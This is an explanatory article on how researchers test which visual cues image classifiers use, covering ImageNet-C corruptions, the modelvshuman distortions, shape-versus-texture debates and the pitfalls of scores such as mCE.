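# Testing which visual cues an image classifier uses with corrupted, filtered and altered images: ImageNet-C, modelvshuman and related tests

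## What it means for a classifier to rely on a visual cue

An image classifier is a program that assigns a digital picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "tabby cat" or "fire truck". Modern classifiers are neural networks. Training automatically adjusts their millions of numerical weights using labelled examples, so nobody specifies which properties of a picture they should use. A cue is a property of an image that carries information about the object's class. For a cat, cues may include its outline, coat and colours, as well as background objects such as a sofa. To find out which cues a network depends on, researchers alter test images, for instance by blurring them, adding noise or swapping surface patterns, and record how the network's labels change. Standard image sets for these tests include ImageNet-C (photographs degraded in 15 ways) and modelvshuman (17 sets of altered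 images with human answers for comparison). Researchers have long argued about how much the results prove.

Most of the tests start from ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million photographs that people have checked and sorted into more than 20,000 categories. The annual competition built on it used 1,000 of these classes, and in most papers "ImageNet" means that smaller set. From 2012 on, it had 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images, each with a single label (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). Paid online workers voted on whether each picture showed the named object, and when the organisers checked 1,500 test images by hand they found five wrong labels. The choice of classes affects which cues are useful, since 120 of them are dog breeds and an outline separates a dog from a truck much more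 easily than it separates two terriers.

Accuracy is the share of test images that a network labels correctly, and error is the share it gets wrong. The network computes a score for every class. Top-1 accuracy counts an image as correct only if the right class has the highest score, while top-5 accuracy counts it if the right class is among the five highest. Top-5 accuracy was the competition's main criterion, according to *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014), which introduced the VGG networks. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports that the winning top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, compared with about 5% for a trained person. In ordinary photographs, all the cues indicate the same class, so high accuracy on them doesn't show whether a network uses outlines or fur.

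Convolutional neural networks (CNNs) and vision transformers, the two families of network that recur in the literature, differ in how far across the image each layer can combine information. In a CNN, each unit in the lowest layer computes its value from a small window of neighbouring pixels, and each unit in a higher layer does so from a small window of the results of the layer below. The area of the picture that can influence a unit (its receptive field) therefore grows with depth, and in the highest layers it covers the whole image, as Kriegeskorte (2015) explains in a review of such networks. The vision transformer described in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cuts the image into square patches and combines information from all of them at every layer. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) reports measurements confirming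 that the lower layers of transformers have access to more global information than those of CNNs. Either kind of network can therefore, in principle, relate a cat's ears to its tail, but experiments are needed to find out whether a trained one does.

### Outline, fur and blur

Suppose we make three pictures from a photograph of a tabby cat on a dark sofa. The first is the cat's outline filled with black. The second is a square cut from its flank and enlarged to fill the frame. The third is the whole photograph, blurred until the coat turns smooth grey and only a pale mass with two bumps on top remains.

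The black figure keeps the cat's global shape, which is its whole outline. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) defines shape more broadly, as the set of contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form. This also includes contours inside the silhouette, such as the line of a foreleg against the chest. Local shape is the form of the parts, such as an ear, a paw or the slit of an eye. It can distinguish objects that global shape can't. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an iPod and a comic book, which are both rectangles and differ only in their parts.

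The enlarged square of flank shows texture. Its statistics stay the same across the region, so any two samples have much the same mixture of light and dark and the same spacing of hairs. By this definition, which Geirhos and colleagues take from earlier work, a single bottle has a shape, while a picture packed with bottles is a texture. Other groups define texture differently. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) also include fine surface detail and rapid local variation, which could cover a single whisker even though nothing about it repeats. Kim and colleagues require a pattern that remains recognisable in patches of several sizes. Two laboratories can therefore report different amounts of "texture use" for the same network partly because they have removed different things.

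Edges are places where brightness or colour changes abruptly. They can come from texture as well as shape, since a tabby cat's stripes produce edges just as its outline does. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, suspected that CNNs do not distinguish between the two kinds. Colour is the simplest cue to isolate, because converting a photograph to greyscale removes it and leaves the layout unchanged.

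The blurred cat illustrates spatial frequency, which is how quickly brightness changes across an image. Using an idea that goes back to the mathematician Joseph Fourier, one can build any picture by adding together many striped patterns, each with smoothly alternating light and dark bands and its own width, direction, position and contrast. Wide bands are low frequencies and supply the coarse layout, while narrow bands are high frequencies and supply the fine detail. A computer can work out how much of each pattern a photograph contains, discard some of the patterns and add up the rest. A low-pass filter keeps the wide bands and gives the blurred cat. A high-pass filter keeps the narrow bands and gives something like a pencil drawing, with whiskers and hairs still sharp but the broad areas of light and shade gone.

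Shape and texture can each contain both high and low spatial frequencies. A crisp outline needs both, and a tiger's stripes are a texture made largely of low frequencies. Blurring removes fine detail from contours as well as textures, so a network that fails on blurred images may not be relying on texture.

### Removing a cue, covering it, or setting it against another

Nearly all the tests use one of three designs. The most direct is to remove a cue and measure how much accuracy falls. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017) did this with colour. Three CNNs of the time sorted photographs into 16 everyday categories, and their accuracy fell by 4.81 percentage points on average when the photographs were grey, so colour helped these networks, but not by much. People lost 1.88 points, a drop that was not statistically significant.

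A researcher can also leave the cue in place and cover it with random variation. In the same study, the experimenters added a random value to each pixel. At a noise width of 0.1 (on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1), the accuracy of the CNN VGG-16 fell from 89.91% on clean images to 44.02%, while human accuracy fell from 80.50% to 75.13%. Experimenters can raise the noise in small steps to see where performance drops, but it is hard to say what the noise covers. Photographs have little contrast at high frequencies, so this kind of noise hides fine detail first, but it disturbs every frequency to some extent.

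In the remaining design, two cues in one image point to different classes, and the chosen label shows which cue had more influence. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues used style transfer, an algorithm that redraws one picture with the surface statistics of another, to give a cat the skin texture of an elephant. The CNNs they tested mostly labelled such images by texture, while people mostly labelled them by shape.

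### Reliance and preference

Removing a cue tests a model's reliance on it, which is how much accuracy falls without the cue. Putting two cues that point to different classes in one image tests the model's preference, which is the cue it follows. A model does not necessarily prefer the cue it relies on most, as an invented case shows.

Suppose a network gives each class points and outputs the class with the most. In one photograph of a cat, the coat contributes 3 points to "cat" and the outline 2, while the best wrong class gets 1 point from the background, so "cat" wins by 5 to 1. Smoothing away the coat's texture leaves "cat" ahead by 2 to 1. Replacing the coat with elephant skin gives "elephant" 3 points and "cat" 2, so the network outputs "elephant". If most images resemble this one, the network classifies by texture in nearly every case where texture and outline conflict, but loses hardly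 any accuracy when texture is removed.

The same arithmetic shows a weakness in the removal test. If the outline is removed instead of the coat, "cat" still wins, by 3 to 1. Removing one cue at a time therefore suggests that the network relies on neither, although it fails when both are removed. Cues in natural photographs are redundant, so a small loss of accuracy after removing one cue may mean only that the network could use another.

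Something similar to the invented case happens in practice. Burgert and colleagues smoothed the texture out of photographs and found that a standard ResNet-50, a CNN that researchers often test, kept about 80% of its original accuracy. On conflict images, the same type of network had chosen the texture's class in roughly three quarters of the decisions that matched either cue.

Preference scores are also limited because they are ratios. The usual score, shape bias, is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either the shape or the texture. Kim and colleagues point out that a model that identifies 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures scores the same as one that identifies 80% and 20%. The score can also rise because a network has become worse at textures, with no gain on shapes. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) object to setting shape against texture at all, since people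 and models may well use both cues at once (*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*).

### From "it fails on these images" to "it relies on this cue"

That inference needs two assumptions. One is that the alteration affects only the intended cue. In practice, this is approximately true at best. Blurring the cat's fur also softens its outline. Burgert and colleagues concede that their filters reduce texture but don't eliminate it. They also concede that cutting an image into tiles and shuffling them to disrupt shape adds a block pattern, which may itself affect a network.

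The other assumption is that the network fails because the cue is missing, not because the image is unlike those it was trained on. Researchers call such unfamiliar images out-of-distribution. For example, a network trained on photographs has seldom if ever processed a solid black figure on a white background. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues found that CNNs were far less accurate than people on silhouettes and edge drawings. This suggests that CNNs make poor use of shape, but the researchers acknowledged that the unfamiliar format could also explain the gap, so they turned to conflict images, which look more like photographs.

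Silhouettes have also been used to argue the opposite, that CNNs are sensitive to shape. In *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016) tested three CNNs on coloured drawings of common objects, and the networks were 80% to 90% accurate. Accuracy fell by about 15% when the drawings were grey and by a further 30% when only silhouettes remained. It was still far above chance, although the networks had not been trained on drawings.

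Success on an altered image is stronger evidence than failure. If a network correctly classifies a silhouette, the outline was evidently enough, since the unfamiliar format can only have made the task harder. If it fails, the cause may be the missing texture, the unfamiliar format, or both. Even if a test clearly showed that texture decides the label, the network might also have captured shape. Baker and colleagues call this the latency problem, meaning that a network may contain usable information that another cue overshadows.

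### Assembled shapes or local texture

Between about 2015 and 2019, researchers had two competing accounts of how CNNs recognise objects. In the older one, which Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues named the shape hypothesis, the lower layers detect edges, the middle layers combine them into parts such as wheels, and the upper layers combine parts into whole objects. Kriegeskorte wrote that a network acquires "complex knowledge about the kinds of shapes associated with each category". Evidence for this account came from images of what activates individual units, which grow more complex from layer to layer, and from behaviour such as naming silhouettes. Kriegeskorte warned, however, that researchers had chosen to show units that were easy to interpret. He also used "shape" broadly, to include features of any complexity defined by differences in brightness or colour.

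The rival texture hypothesis holds that textures matter more to CNNs than the global shapes of objects. Brendel and Bethge (2019) gave striking evidence for it in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*. They replaced many of ResNet-50's 3×3 convolutions with 1×1 convolutions to keep the receptive field small. The resulting networks, BagNets, score each small patch of the image separately for every class and then average the scores. The position of a patch and its relation to other patches don't affect the result, so a BagNet cannot recognise a cat by its overall outline.

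Geirhos and colleagues compared BagNets of three sizes with an ordinary ResNet-50. The share of the picture that one patch covers is calculated using the usual input size of 224×224 pixels.

| Network | Largest area a unit can combine | Share of the image | Top-5 accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 9×9 pixels | 0.2% | 70.0% |
| BagNet-17 | 17×17 pixels | 0.6% | 80.3% |
| BagNet-33 | 33×33 pixels | 2.2% | 86.4% |
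| ResNet-50 | whole image | 100% | 92.9% |

Brendel and Bethge report slightly higher figures, 80.5% for 17 pixels and 87.6% for 33. The 17-pixel network roughly matches AlexNet, the CNN that won the 2012 competition.

These results show that local evidence is enough to classify most of ImageNet, which is a finding about the dataset as much as about networks. They do not show that an ordinary CNN works the same way. The gap at the top of the table is also larger than it looks, since an error of 13.6% is nearly twice an error of 7.1%. To test whether ordinary CNNs do rely on local evidence, Brendel and Bethge scrambled images in a way that kept local statistics but destroyed the layout. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found many of the pictures very hard to recognize. The scrambling method does not work for ResNets, however. Brendel and Bethge also masked separate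 parts of an image to see whether the effects added up, as they must in a BagNet. In VGG-16 they nearly did for parts more than 30 pixels apart, but deeper, more accurate networks departed further from this pattern.

A local cue is not necessarily a texture. When Brendel and Bethge looked up which patches gave BagNets the strongest evidence, they found beaks for flamingos, lettering for book jackets, and human fingers against a greenish background for the tench, a fish that anglers like to hold up for the camera. Because a beak is a local shape, the BagNet results are strong evidence that a network can do well on ImageNet without global shape, but much weaker evidence that it relies on textures such as fur or brickwork. Baker and colleagues had already drawn a similar distinction using a different method, concluding that CNNs have access to local shape but not to global shape.

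Later work has mostly moved to this middle ground, but the disagreement continues. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend chiefly on local shape, and that modern training considerably reduces this dependence. Doshi and colleagues built pairs of pictures by arranging the same 16 tiles in two ways, for example to show a wolf and an elephant. BagNets stay near chance on these pairs, as expected, while the best recent vision transformers approach human scores. However, *Comparative Vision Science*, an undated summary of research at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, still lists heavy reliance on texture among the main differences between machine and human vision.

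## Choosing distorted images and scoring a model on them

Testing a classifier on altered images requires choosing the alterations and summarizing thousands of right and wrong answers in a few numbers. The standard set, ImageNet-C, comes from research on reliability, and its corruptions resemble the effects of cameras, weather and file compression on photographs. Another set comes from the study of human vision and contains photographs degraded in controlled steps.

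### ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, set out to measure how often a classifier is right on poor-quality images. They call an algorithmic degradation such as noise, blur or fog a corruption, and define corruption robustness as an average over a set C of corruptions, weighted by how often each occurs in the world:

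corruption robustness = average over c in C of P( f(c(x)) = y )

Here f is the classifier, x an image, y its correct label and c(x) the corrupted image. This measures average-case performance, while most earlier work measured the worst case, which is accuracy after the most damaging small change that someone could tailor to a particular network. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to show which classifiers are preferable in safety-critical applications, not to find out which cues a classifier uses, and none of their corruptions removes exactly one cue.

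ImageNet-C applies 15 corruptions, at five severities each, to the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, which gives 3.75 million test images. The mildest severity does little harm, while the strongest leaves images nearly unrecognisable. Some corruptions vary randomly between images, so each fog cloud, for instance, is unique. Networks are supposed to be trained on ordinary photographs, with the 15 corruptions used only for testing. Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four extra corruptions for tuning (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and colour saturation), which is why some later papers count 19.

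The corruptions fall into four groups. In the noise group, Gaussian noise imitates low light, shot noise imitates the effect of the discrete nature of light, and impulse noise imitates bit errors by giving scattered pixels wrong values. Noise adds random variation at every pixel or at scattered ones and hides anything fainter. The blur group (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom) removes fine detail by mixing neighbouring pixels.

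The weather group is more mixed. Snow and frost cover parts of the object with new patterns, fog covers the whole image in a smooth haze, and the brightness corruption makes the whole image lighter. The corruptions in the digital group have even less in common. Lowering the contrast makes every contour fainter without moving it. The elastic transform stretches or squeezes small regions, which distorts local shape but leaves most of the colour unchanged. The other two are pixelation and JPEG compression, which adds artefacts of its own.

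The groups therefore reflect what caused the damage and are a poor guide to which cue it affects. The benchmark also weights all 15 corruptions equally, since nobody knows how often each one occurs in practice. Seven of them are noises or blurs, so damage to fine detail makes up nearly half of any average.

### Which frequencies a corruption changes

It is more useful to describe a corruption by the range of spatial frequencies it alters. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) subtracted each clean image X from its corrupted version C(X), split the difference into striped patterns with the Fourier transform F, and plotted the strength of each pattern, |F(C(X) − X)|, averaged over many images. They used images from CIFAR-10-C, a companion set of small photographs, at severity 3. Gaussian noise was equally strong at all frequencies.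 Fog and contrast changed mostly the low frequencies. The blurs had a larger share of their change at high frequencies, because the difference consists of the detail that blurring removes.

Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, repeated the measurement on 5,000 ImageNet-C images per corruption, at severity 1. Noise and blur again had relatively more of their change at high frequencies than fog, frost, brightness and contrast. They also ranked the corruptions by a single number, which Yin and colleagues had used before them:

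high-frequency share = ‖H(C(X) − X)‖² / ‖C(X) − X‖²

H is a high-pass filter, and the squared double bars mean the sum of the squared pixel values. The result is close to 0 if the corruption changes only the coarse layout and close to 1 if it changes only fine detail. Saikia and colleagues warn that storing the ImageNet-C images as JPEG files leaves traces in these spectra.

The labels "high-frequency" and "low-frequency" are easy to read too much into. Fog also changes high frequencies, but so slightly that the changes only show up on a logarithmic scale, as *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) shows. Researchers disagree about how to label blur. Yin and colleagues and Saikia and colleagues count it as high-frequency. *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (2021) puts noise, pixelation and JPEG compression in the high group, weather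 and contrast in the low group, and everything else, including blurs, in the middle. *Robust Image Classification Using A Low-Pass Activation Function and DCT Augmentation* (2020) classes blur as low-frequency because it removes high-frequency information.

Much of this disagreement comes from the comparison each group makes. Blurring leaves the low frequencies in an image. Which frequencies it changes most depends on whether we measure the change in absolute terms or relative to the original content, because photographs have little high-frequency content to lose. *Robust Classification by Coupling Data Mollification with Label Smoothing* (2024) measured the absolute change with a close relative of the Fourier transform and found that, for blurs, it shrinks exponentially as frequency rises. Yin and colleagues use "high" and "low" relative to the spectrum of ordinary photographs, and by that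 standard a blur is a high-frequency corruption.

Contrast is the most misleading case. Lowering the contrast to a fraction k pulls every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, towards mid-grey:

new value = k × old value + (1 − k)/2

Scaling an image's contrast by k changes each pixel by (1 − k) × (0.5 − old value), which gives a faint negative of the photograph. Apart from overall brightness, this change has the same spectrum as the photograph, so it consists mostly of low frequencies. But the operation multiplies all frequencies by the same k, so a cat's whiskers fade by the same proportion as its broad shape. The label "low-frequency corruption" therefore describes where most of the altered energy lies, but here it doesn't identify which cue has been removed.

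### The twelve distortions of Geirhos and colleagues

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) used a method from experiments on human vision. They distorted photographs in steps, from no distortion to a level at which recognition breaks down, and plotted accuracy at every step. People and networks sorted the same kinds of image into 16 everyday categories such as dog, car and chair, and the people completed 82,880 trials.

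| Distortion | What it does | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | Removes colour | Colour, grey |
| Opponent colour | Swaps each colour for its opposite at the same luminance | Original, swapped |
| Contrast | Pulls pixel values towards grey | 100, 50, 30, 15, 10, 5, 3 and 1% |
| Uniform noise | Adds a random value between −w and w to each pixel | w = 0, 0.03, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.35, 0.6 and 0.9 |
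| Low-pass filter | Blurs the image | Blur width 0, 1, 3, 7, 10, 15 and 40 pixels |
| High-pass filter | Subtracts a blurred copy, which leaves fine detail | Blur width 3, 1.5, 1, 0.7, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.4 pixels, plus the original |
| Phase noise | Shifts each striped pattern by a random amount | Up to 0, 30, 60, 90, 120, 150 and 180 degrees |
| Power equalisation | Gives every image the same average strength at each frequency | Original, equalised |
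| Rotation | Turns the image | 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees |
| Eidolon I | Displaces local structure, coherence 1.0 | Reach 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 |
| Eidolon II | The same, coherence 0.3 | The same |
| Eidolon III | The same, coherence 0.0 | The same |

(The paper counts eight low-pass levels but lists only the seven shown here.)

Several of these come closer to isolating a cue than anything in ImageNet-C. The two filters separate coarse layout from fine detail. A narrower blur makes the high-pass test harder, because subtracting a barely blurred copy from the image leaves little but the finest detail. At the narrowest settings the picture is nearly uniform grey.

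Each striped pattern in the Fourier description has a strength and a position, and an edge appears where many patterns line up. Phase noise shifts the positions, which breaks up edges, but unlike a filter it leaves the strength of every pattern unchanged. Power equalisation keeps the positions and replaces each strength with its average over all test images.

An eidolon is an image whose structure an algorithm has scrambled in a controlled way. The "reach" setting controls how strong the scrambling is. The "coherence" setting controls how local and global structure relate to each other, and at high coherence the local structure survives even when the global structure is gone. Eidolon I uses high coherence, so it could in principle show whether a network can classify images from local structure alone.

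Even in this more careful set, some tests change several things at once. Only the colour and opponent-colour tests used colour photographs, and all the others started from grey images. For the uniform-noise test, for example, the experimenters converted each photograph to greyscale and lowered its contrast to 30% of its original level before adding the noise.

They reduced the contrast to limit clipping, which sets values outside the permitted range of 0 to 1 to pure black or white. At 30% contrast the pixel values lie between 0.35 and 0.65, so noise of up to ±0.35 never pushes a pixel out of range. At the strongest level, w = 0.9, the program still had to clip 44.4% of the pixels. Lower contrast also makes the noise stronger relative to the picture than its width suggests. The picture spans only 0.3 of the scale, so a width of 0.1 is as strong as a width of about 0.33 would be at full contrast.

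The three changes can be separated by comparing the right images. At w = 0 the image is grey and has 30% contrast but no noise, so the fall in accuracy from w = 0 to a higher level is the effect of noise on a low-contrast grey image. The fall in accuracy from an ordinary colour photograph to a noisy image is the effect of all three changes and shouldn't be reported as sensitivity to noise.

The test photographs came from the ImageNet training set, so the networks had already trained on them. This probably raises their baseline accuracy on undistorted images and exaggerates the drop on distorted ones. ImageNet-C avoids this problem by using validation images.

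### Corruption error and mCE

Some corruptions are much harder than others, and Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to put them on a common scale before averaging. They chose AlexNet as a reference. If E₁ to E₅ are a network's top-1 error rates on one corruption at the five severities, and A₁ to A₅ are AlexNet's, the corruption error (CE) is

CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

usually multiplied by 100. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 CEs. AlexNet has an mCE of 100 by definition, and lower is better.

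A network can have a low mCE merely because it makes few errors on any image. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore add a relative version, which subtracts each network's error on clean images (E₀ and A₀) first:

relative CE = [(E₁ − E₀) + … + (E₅ − E₀)] / [(A₁ − A₀) + … + (A₅ − A₀)]

The relative mCE is the average over the 15 corruptions. ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7 and a relative mCE of 105.0. It loses slightly more accuracy under corruption than AlexNet does, and its better mCE comes from its lower clean error (23.9% against 43.5%). Some other designs improved on both measures. For example, ResNeXt-50, a variant of ResNet-50, had an mCE of 68.2 and a relative mCE of 88.6.

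A CE gives a network's error rate as a percentage of AlexNet's, so a row of CEs doesn't directly show which corruptions the network handles worst. ResNet-50 has a CE of 80 for Gaussian noise and 57 for brightness. AlexNet is wrong on 88.6% of the images with Gaussian noise and 56.5% of the brightened ones, so ResNet-50 is wrong on about 71% and 32%.

CE and error rank the elastic transform differently for ResNet-50. Its CE of 85 is the model's second highest, above all three kinds of noise. But AlexNet's error on elastic images is fairly low, at 64.6%, so a CE of 85 corresponds to an error of only about 55%, among the five lowest in the set. A high CE can mean that a corruption is hard for ResNet-50 or that AlexNet does relatively well on it.

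Relative CE has the same problem more severely, because its denominator, AlexNet's increase in error from clean to corrupted images, can be small. On JPEG compression, that increase is only about 17 points. SqueezeNet, a small CNN, has a relative CE of 229 there, in large part because AlexNet tolerates compression unusually well.

Hendrycks and Dietterich acknowledge that the choice of reference is arbitrary and that any baseline will do, but the choice can change which of two models scores better. On CIFAR-10-C, Yin and colleagues used an ordinarily trained network as the reference, so that network's mCE was 100. An adversarially trained network (one trained on images with worst-case changes added) had a higher average accuracy on the corrupted images, 81% against 77%, but a worse mCE, 108. The reference network misclassifies only about 5% of brightened images, while the adversarially trained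 network misclassifies about 13%. This ratio of roughly 2.5 outweighs several solid gains on noise and blur.

Averaging 15 corruptions into one number also hides differences in which cues models use. Saikia and colleagues fine-tuned one version of ResNet-50 to withstand noise and blur and another to withstand changes of contrast. Their mCEs were nearly equal, at 52.6 and 52.8, but the first did better than their common starting point on most high-frequency corruptions and worse on the low-frequency ones, while the second improved on most of the low-frequency ones.

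### The share of clean accuracy kept

A simpler score divides a network's accuracy on corrupted images by its accuracy on clean ones. It needs no reference network and comes close to measuring reliance on a visual cue. Yin and colleagues published the raw accuracies of a ResNet-50 on 12 of the 15 corruptions, averaged over the five severities. The network was 76.2% accurate on clean images. The table lists the share of that accuracy it kept beside the figures from Hendrycks and Dietterich, whose ResNet-50 was trained separately and had almost the same clean accuracy.

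| Corruption | AlexNet's error | ResNet-50's CE | ResNet-50's accuracy (Yin and colleagues) | Share of clean accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 88.6% | 80 | 44.9% | 59% |
| Shot noise | 89.4% | 82 | 42.9% | 56% |
| Impulse noise | 92.3% | 83 | 42.1% | 55% |
| Defocus blur | 82.0% | 75 | 50.2% | 66% |
| Glass blur | 82.6% | 89 | 41.9% | 55% |
| Zoom blur | 79.8% | 80 | 36.6% | 48% |
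| Fog | 81.9% | 66 | 57.2% | 75% |
| Brightness | 56.5% | 57 | 69.8% | 91% |
| Contrast | 85.3% | 71 | 44.5% | 58% |
| Elastic transform | 64.6% | 85 | 56.4% | 74% |
| Pixelation | 71.8% | 77 | 58.3% | 76% |
| JPEG compression | 60.7% | 77 | 66.3% | 87% |

We can't conclude from the noise rows alone that the network relies on fine detail. It loses more than 40% of its accuracy when random speckle covers fine detail, but it keeps only 58% when contrast is lowered, practically the same as under Gaussian noise. Lowering contrast adds no speckle, and most of the change it makes is at low frequencies.

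The harm from lower contrast doesn't show that the network relies on coarse layout, either. Lowering contrast fades all frequencies equally. Fog is the only other mainly low-frequency corruption in the table that hides anything, and it does much less harm. A more cautious explanation is that very faint images cause errors because they are unlike the training photographs, whichever cue the network uses. Noisy images could cause errors for the same reason.

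Noise and contrast do not always lower accuracy by nearly the same amount. Converting the CEs of Hendrycks and Dietterich back into accuracies gives about 29% on Gaussian noise and 39% on contrast for their ResNet-50, so noise does more damage. Contrast still removes nearly half of the network's accuracy, and the quick reading is wrong there too.

The share of its clean-image accuracy that a model keeps on distorted images does not correct for guessing. This hardly matters with 1,000 classes, where random guessing is right 0.1% of the time. With 16 categories it is right 6.25% of the time, so a network that is 90% accurate on clean images would keep about 7% of its accuracy by answering at random.

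### Choices that change the score

**Mapping 1,000 classes to 16.** People can't choose quickly among 1,000 labels, so studies that compare people with networks use a few broad categories. Geirhos and colleagues assigned a subset of the ImageNet classes to 16 categories and ignored the rest. They added up the network's probabilities for the classes in each category and took the category with the highest sum as its answer.

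Adding up class probabilities favours categories that contain many classes. If a distortion is so strong that the network gives every class the same probability, 0.001, the many dog breeds add up to over 0.1, and "dog" beats every smaller category. ResNet-152 did tend to answer "dog" or "bird" on images with phase noise, but it answered "bottle" to almost everything with strong uniform noise. Geirhos and colleagues found that the frequency of the classes did not fully explain these biases.

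In the newer benchmark *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) assigned 285 classes to 16 categories and averaged the probabilities within each category so that larger categories would have no advantage. They credit the idea to Geirhos and colleagues, who describe summing the probabilities. Averaging can favor small categories instead. For example, a network might give 0.9 to "German shepherd" and 0.05 to one class in a category of two. If there are 100 dog classes, "dog" averages 0.009 and the small category 0.025, so the answer isn't "dog" even though almost all the probability went to a dog class.

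Mapping fine classes to broad categories also affects which cues appear to matter. A blur that makes two terrier breeds indistinguishable lowers a 1,000-class score but may not change a 16-category score, because both breeds count as dogs. Scores on fine and broad classes therefore can't be compared directly.

**Image size.** The same blur, measured in pixels, destroys far more of a small image than of a large one. An earlier version of the ImageNet-C paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), reports that results on 32×32 images do not predict robustness on larger ones. Conclusions from CIFAR-10-C, including the spectra of Yin and colleagues, therefore call for caution, and it is valuable that Saikia and colleagues repeated the work on full-size images. Image size can also differ slightly between people and networks. In the first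 half of their experiments, Geirhos and colleagues showed people 256×256 images while the networks processed only the central 224×224 pixels. For the second half they shrank the images to 224×224 for both.

Hendrycks and Dietterich distribute ImageNet-C as lightly compressed JPEG files, so an image with Gaussian noise also has a little compression damage. Other researchers avoid this by computing the corruptions in memory just before the test. The choice can greatly change a model's accuracy. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, trained the CNN InceptionV3 on noisy images. At the highest severity of Gaussian noise, it was 57% accurate on images corrupted in memory and 10% accurate on the stored files, although people can hardly see any difference between the two versions.

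Averaged over the five severities, training on noise raised accuracy on Gaussian noise from 40.3% to 67.5% on images kept in memory, but only from 36.6% to 40.3% on the stored files. The measured benefit can therefore depend heavily on the file format.

The storage format lowered an ordinary InceptionV3's score on Gaussian noise by only 3.7 points. The two ResNet-50s discussed above differ by about 16 points on that corruption, so compression alone probably doesn't explain their gap, and other details of training or image preparation probably contribute.

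To address this problem, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) reports most corruptions twice, once with images corrupted in memory and once with the stored files. Geirhos and colleagues compared JPEG with PNG, a lossless format, for their first experiments. They found no noteworthy differences for colour, noise and eidolons. On low-contrast images, both networks and people did better with PNG, people by 2.68% on average, and the later experiments used PNG throughout.

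**Averaging over severities.** The results of Ford and colleagues for an ordinary InceptionV3, with corruptions in memory, show how much an average can hide:

| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 68.2% | 63.4% | 53.9% | 30.7% | 9.7% | 45.2% |
| Fog | 67.3% | 63.8% | 59.5% | 58.1% | 51.0% | 59.9% |

On average, contrast lowers accuracy much more than fog. The two differ very little at severities 1 and 2, and almost all of the gap comes from severities 4 and 5, where accuracy on the contrast images drops sharply. The designers set the severity steps separately for each corruption, so severity 4 of one may not be as harmful as severity 4 of another. Comparisons between corruptions therefore depend partly on how the designers chose the scales. Plotting accuracy against the strength of the distortion, as Geirhos and colleagues do, at least makes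 the chosen strengths visible.

Studies also differ in which severities they include. *SwordBench* (2026) reports that the highest level often hides the object altogether, and leaves it out. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) reports results only at that level.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Recent models do much better than ResNet-50, though the figures are hard to compare because the protocols differ. Li and colleagues tested 58 models, from older CNNs to large vision transformers, on a 16-category version of ImageNet-C. Average accuracy stayed near or above 60%, and the scores were so close together that the benchmark no longer separates strong models well. They attribute this mainly to training on huge collections of web images, which already contain blurred, noisy and compressed pictures. A good score may therefore reflect exposure to these distortions during training.

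Other recent numbers look far worse. For CLIP, a model trained to match web images with their captions, *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives an average accuracy of 25.7% over the 15 corruptions: 13.0% on Gaussian noise, 17.6% on contrast and 55.0% on brightness. Two methods that adjust the model during the test raise the average only to 25.8% and 26.3%. The ResNet-50 of Hendrycks and Dietterich averages about 39% by my reckoning from their tables

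, averaged over all five severities. Taken at face value, these figures would put CLIP well behind a much older CNN, but Li and colleagues observed that models like CLIP do far better on such images than models trained on ImageNet. Testing CLIP only at severity 5 would explain its low figure.

Milder distortions lower CLIP's accuracy much less. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) used its own settings for common distortions and found that glass blur lowered a large CLIP model's ImageNet accuracy by 9.4%.

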